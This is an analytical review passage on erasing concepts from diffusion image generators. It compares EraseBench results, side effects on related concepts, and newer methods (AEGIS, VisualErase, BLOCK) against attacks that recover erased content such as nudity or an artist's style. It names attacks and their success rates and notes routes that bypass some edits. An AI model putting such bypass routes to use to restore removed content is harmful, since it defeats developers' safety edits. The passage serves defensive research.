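Amara and colleagues built a benchmark, EraseBench, to measure the damage that erasing a concept does to related ones. It contains over 100 concepts grouped by relationship. Some look alike, such as cats and tigers, and some are artists with similar styles. Others belong to the same class, such as goldfish and guppies, or are common pairs, such as the sun and the moon. People checked that existing generators could draw each concept well before including it. Each concept has more than ten prompts, and each edited model drew ten pictures per prompt.

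The table shows how often CLIP, used as a classifier, recognised what the prompt asked for. The last column comes from separate edits that each erased one artist. AdvUnlearn searches for adversarial prompts during training and erases those too.

| Edit | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
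| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE did little harm to similar objects, but it often failed to erase the target. ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler all did about the same harm to similar objects, although Receler left the target and its synonyms far less often than ESD did. Among these four edits, erasing objects more thoroughly did no extra harm. When the target was an artist, however, Receler and AdvUnlearn cut the rate for similar artists by more than half, which fits the idea that styles share more of their features than objects do. Erasing one member of a class can harm the other members just as badly. After Receler erased one member, CLIP recognised the others 36.7% of the time, down from 92.1%.

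An edit can also make pictures worse while leaving them recognisable. Amara and colleagues scored pictures with a model trained on people's ratings of visual flaws, where a higher score means fewer flaws. For animals similar to cats, the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 after UCE erased "cat", and to 73.5 after MACE did. Typical flaws were misplaced body parts and cropped animals. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also preferred the original model's quality to that of the model edited with UCE. UCE therefore does more damage than a detection rate of 82.7% shows.

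The choice of anchor may account for some of this damage. Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt for every method that needs an anchor, although Bui and colleagues had found that it does more harm than a concept closely related to the target. Amara and colleagues also tried other anchors and saw no consistent improvement, but the ones they name are "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat. Fuchi and Takagi had already found that both work badly, so the experiment provides little evidence about well-chosen anchors.

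In another of their experiments, a more thorough edit did less harm, which counts against a strict trade-off between removing a concept and preserving others. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms removed it more effectively than erasing it alone, and similar concepts came out with fewer flaws (an average score of 78.3 instead of 71.9). Erasing unrelated concepts along with it gave no such benefit (71.4).

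*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) found heavier losses with more detailed prompts. The study combined each of 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials, any of which could be left out. This gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. Each model generated four images per prompt. An edit targeting "car" was supposed to remove every variant of car and leave other objects, such as buses, forks and handbags, intact.

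| Edit | Target and its variants | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

SPM adds a small adapter to the model instead of changing its existing weights. The losses were greatest for concepts close to the target. For example, after an edit to remove "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

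RECE erased more than UCE and did more damage, which fits a trade-off between the two. But ESD and SPM erased less than UCE and still did more damage, so much of their damage brought no extra erasure. UCE's loss of 25 points is far larger than the loss of about 2 points it showed on similar objects in EraseBench. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so neither figure shows how much damage UCE does in general.

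### Surviving subclasses and stray attributes

An edit can damage concepts related to its target and still fail to remove much of the target itself. Saha and colleagues erased 11 broad classes, such as vehicles, animals and food, then prompted the edited models for members of those classes. For seven of the classes, CLIP still detected the erased class in more than 80% of the pictures after each of the six edits. For vehicles, the rates were 92% to 95%, compared with 96% before editing. The edits worked best on kitchen items and indoor objects, where the rates were still 57% to 66%.

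These failures occur because the edits act mainly on the name "vehicle", which a user asking for a bicycle never types. If a model draws an empty road for "vehicle" but still draws bicycles, the edit has changed how it responds to the word but removed almost none of its knowledge of vehicles.

The obvious remedy would be to list every member of the concept for erasure. Saha and colleagues tried this with "couch" and its 63 variants. When they erased everything at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one by one worked better, although RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch. This improvement would matter little if dozens of successive edits also did more harm to other furniture.

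Erasing a concept can also make a model attach attributes to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues asked for two objects and gave an attribute only to the one targeted for erasure, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". The original model also gave the attribute to the other object 35.0% of the time. The rate rose to 52.1% after UCE, 57.3% after RECE, 58.9% after MACE and about 60% to 61% after the other three edits. After the bench was erased, for instance, the model drew a wooden bird. Attention maps, which show which parts of the picture respond to a word, indicate that "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird.

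This leakage is a nuisance for users, but it may not mean the model has lost an ability. A model that had never learned the word "bench" would also have no bench to apply "wooden" to, and might well apply it to the bird instead. Running the same prompts on a reference model retrained without benches would show how much of the leakage comes from the edit and how much from not knowing the object.

Edited models also leave out more of the details in prompts for whole scenes. Amara and colleagues had a language model turn each prompt into questions about what the picture should contain, then answer them from the picture. For prompts without the erased concept, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6% to 74.3% after UCE, 68.6% after AdvUnlearn and 67.9% after MACE. After MACE erased "cat", a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced parts of the landscape but no tiger.

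### Can an edit be thorough and gentle?

Some newer methods aim to resist recovery without the usual damage. *AEGIS* (2026) starts from a weakness in ESD, which trains on a single name for the target. The paper compares the model's noise predictions before and after ESD erases "nudity". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed much less.

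To cover the whole group, AEGIS learns a word vector v that has nearly the same effect as the target's name in both the original and the edited model. It does this by reducing

‖e(v) − new e(target)‖² + ‖e(v) − e(target)‖²

where e is the original model's prediction and new e is the edited model's. The method then uses v in ESD's formula, training the edited model towards

e(no text) − η × (e(v) − e(no text))

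During this training, the method keeps updating an adversarial prompt to bring the target back. The learned vector v may lie near the centre of the group of related words, so that steering away from it also affects the synonyms. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the vector clearly helps. Without it, one attack on the nudity edit succeeded 52.1% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the full method.

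To protect other concepts, AEGIS limits how far the weights move and needs no list of things to preserve. Let d be the distance and direction that the weights have already moved from their original values. If the next erasing step would take them farther away, the method changes it to

corrected step = step − ω × (step · d) / ‖d‖² × d

Suppose two weights have moved by d = (1, 0) and the next step is (0.3, 0.4). With ω = 1, the corrected step is (0, 0.4), because the method removes the part that increases the distance. The method starts with ω = 0 so that erasure can begin, and raises ω later.

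The table shows how often UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for adversarial prompts, recovered the target. The first three columns of results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Target | ESD | STEREO | AEGIS | AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.2% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Van Gogh | 36% | 30% | 12% | 28% |
| Church | 60% | 28% | 6% | 16% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS also beat STEREO on image quality for all three targets. FID rose from 16.7 in the original model to 17.4, 17.3 and 19.1 with AEGIS, and to 18.3, 20.4 and 20.6 with STEREO. Since AEGIS did better on both robustness and image quality, there is good evidence that STEREO does more damage than its robustness requires.

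These comparisons aren't evidence that AEGIS removes the knowledge, because their attacks all search for text, and one of them, P4D, still recovered Van Gogh's style in 36% of attempts. Attacks that use learned word vectors, half-finished pictures or further training are harder tests. Keeping the weights close to their original values may make the edit easier to undo, because further training would have to change them less. The FID scores also come from everyday captions, so they can miss damage to the model's ability to produce other painters' styles or other religious buildings.

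### Redirecting half-finished pictures

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training on pictures of the target itself. It pairs each picture with an edited copy that shows the same scene without the target. A painting in Van Gogh's style becomes a realistic picture, Taylor Swift's face becomes that of an invented person, and a nude figure gets clothes. It used 1,000 pairs for Van Gogh, 50 for Swift and 109 for nudity.

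During training, the program adds noise to the picture of the target, and the denoiser learns to predict whatever noise would lead to the edited copy:

new target noise = actual noise + (α/σ) × (picture − edited copy)

Here α and σ are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. Suppose α is 0.8, σ is 0.6, and a single number is 1.0 in the picture, 0.4 in the edited copy and 0.5 in the actual noise. The mixture is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the formula gives 0.5 + (0.8/0.6) × (1.0 − 0.4) = 1.3. Removing that much noise from the mixture leaves (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.3)/0.8 = 0.4, the value in the edited copy.

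The denoiser learns this with the prompt and with an empty prompt. A retention loss also keeps the denoiser's predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's. The method therefore covers half-finished pictures of the target, which concept ablation usually leaves out, and the prediction without text, which ESD's objective omits.

Xiang and colleagues tested their edits with seven attacks. Five search for prompts, one learns a word vector, and the last, TINA+, uses no text and searches for starting noise by inversion. None of them recovered Van Gogh's style after these edits, but TINA+ recovered it in 46% of cases after STEREO, an older edit, and in 60% to 74% after the other older edits. For Taylor Swift, TINA+ succeeded in 6% of cases after Xiang and colleagues' edit and in 94% after STEREO.

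What each training term contributes separately is directly relevant to the trade-off. These results are for Van Gogh, and a higher FID means more general damage.

| Training | Recovered by TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 14.0 |
| With the prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| With the empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus the retention loss | 0% | 14.7 |

Training with the empty prompt gave nearly all the resistance to recovery, but it did a lot of damage to the model's other pictures. The retention loss then repaired most of that damage without bringing the style back. This is the best evidence so far that much of the damage comes from particular methods and is not a necessary result of making a concept hard to recover.

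The results for nudity depend heavily on which test is used to judge the pictures. By Xiang and colleagues' own test, which requires recognisable anatomy, no attack on VisualErase succeeded more than 0.1% of the time. NudeNet, the usual detector, flagged 30.5% of cases under UnlearnDiffAtk and 19.5% under TINA+. Xiang and colleagues show that NudeNet often flags covered people, male torsos and even puppets, so their stricter test is reasonable. However, their test missed 4 of the 19 nude pictures in the set they used to choose its thresholds. By NudeNet's count, STEREO did slightly better than VisualErase against UnlearnDiffAtk, at 25.4%, but far worse against TINA+, at 97.5%.

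No one has tested VisualErase against further training, and Xiang and colleagues didn't measure how the edit affected images in other painters' styles or images of singers who look like Taylor Swift. Their quality scores, like those in *AEGIS*, come from everyday captions. The edited copies do guide the model to keep the rest of each scene, but they don't include Monet's paintings.

### Forgetting a concept or learning to overwrite it?

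Even a score of 0% doesn't show whether VisualErase destroyed the knowledge. To turn a half-finished Van Gogh into a realistic picture, the denoiser has to respond to the features that mark it as a Van Gogh. A model that had never learned his style would probably just remove the remaining noise from a nearly finished painting, without making it realistic.

The TINA+ results suggest the same thing. If inversion also works on denoisers that never learned the concept, a reference model retrained without it would score above zero on this test, so an edited model that scores zero is blocking the target more strongly than missing knowledge alone would. In some pictures, the model with the nudity edit drew a blur over the body parts it would otherwise have shown, which suggests that it still had information about where they belonged.

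VisualErase may therefore have taught the model to recognise the target and paint over it. This would change more than the model's response to the target's name. It might also be more useful to a developer than a model that doesn't know the target, because it works on pictures that someone else has started. But it would be a learned response, and further training might weaken it. Comparing relearning speed with that of a reference model retrained without the target, and running TINA+ on Blank Canvas Diffusion, would help distinguish this from real forgetting.

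### Do these findings apply to newer models?

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and specific rates don't carry over well even to closely related models. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded two to three times as often against AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as on 1.4. The two versions have similar denoisers but different text encoders and training data. The AEGIS paper suggests that these differences make concepts more entangled, though it doesn't test the text encoder and the data separately. The comparison between methods was more stable, as AEGIS still beat the other edits tested on 2.1. Saha and colleagues found similar side effects in versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1.

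Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX differ more from earlier models because they lack separate cross-attention layers. According to Kumar and colleagues, the older training methods need too much compute at this size, and their objectives often suit only one type of model. Closed-form edits need far less compute, but Kumar and colleagues report the familiar problem that weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones spoil the pictures, especially after several removals in a row.

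Their own method, BLOCK, replaces the layer after the text encoder with a small network called a transcoder:

features = TopK(A × text vector + a)

output = B × features + b

A and B are learned matrices, and a and b are learned lists of numbers. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Kumar and colleagues chose it over the usual penalty on large features, which shrinks features without cleanly switching them off and leaves many that never activate. The training data is easy to collect because it is only the original layer's inputs and outputs for a set of prompts, and collecting it doesn't require generating images.

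If each feature stands for one thing, redirecting the target's features should harm other concepts less than changing weights that many concepts share. On FLUX, BLOCK removed artistic styles with up to 21 percentage points higher accuracy than the methods it was compared with, and preserved other styles and objects better. Kumar and colleagues report that BLOCK withstands adversarial prompts and still works after a series of removals.

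But BLOCK leaves every layer that draws the picture unchanged. This is largely why it does little damage to the model's other outputs, but it also means that BLOCK can suppress a concept but can't destroy the knowledge of it stored in those layers. Adversarial prompts have to pass through the new layer, so the reported resistance to them is plausible. A half-finished picture, or starting noise found by inversion, bypasses that layer and would be processed by the original weights.

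The reasoning from older models therefore applies to newer ones better than the numbers do. In any architecture, an edit that changes only how text enters the model leaves the rest of the model's knowledge in place. It is still unknown whether a deeper edit can remove a concept thoroughly from a model with 12 billion parameters without doing much other damage. VisualErase doesn't depend on cross-attention in principle, and a flow-matching model could learn to move toward the edited copy in much the same way. However, Xiang and colleagues tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.
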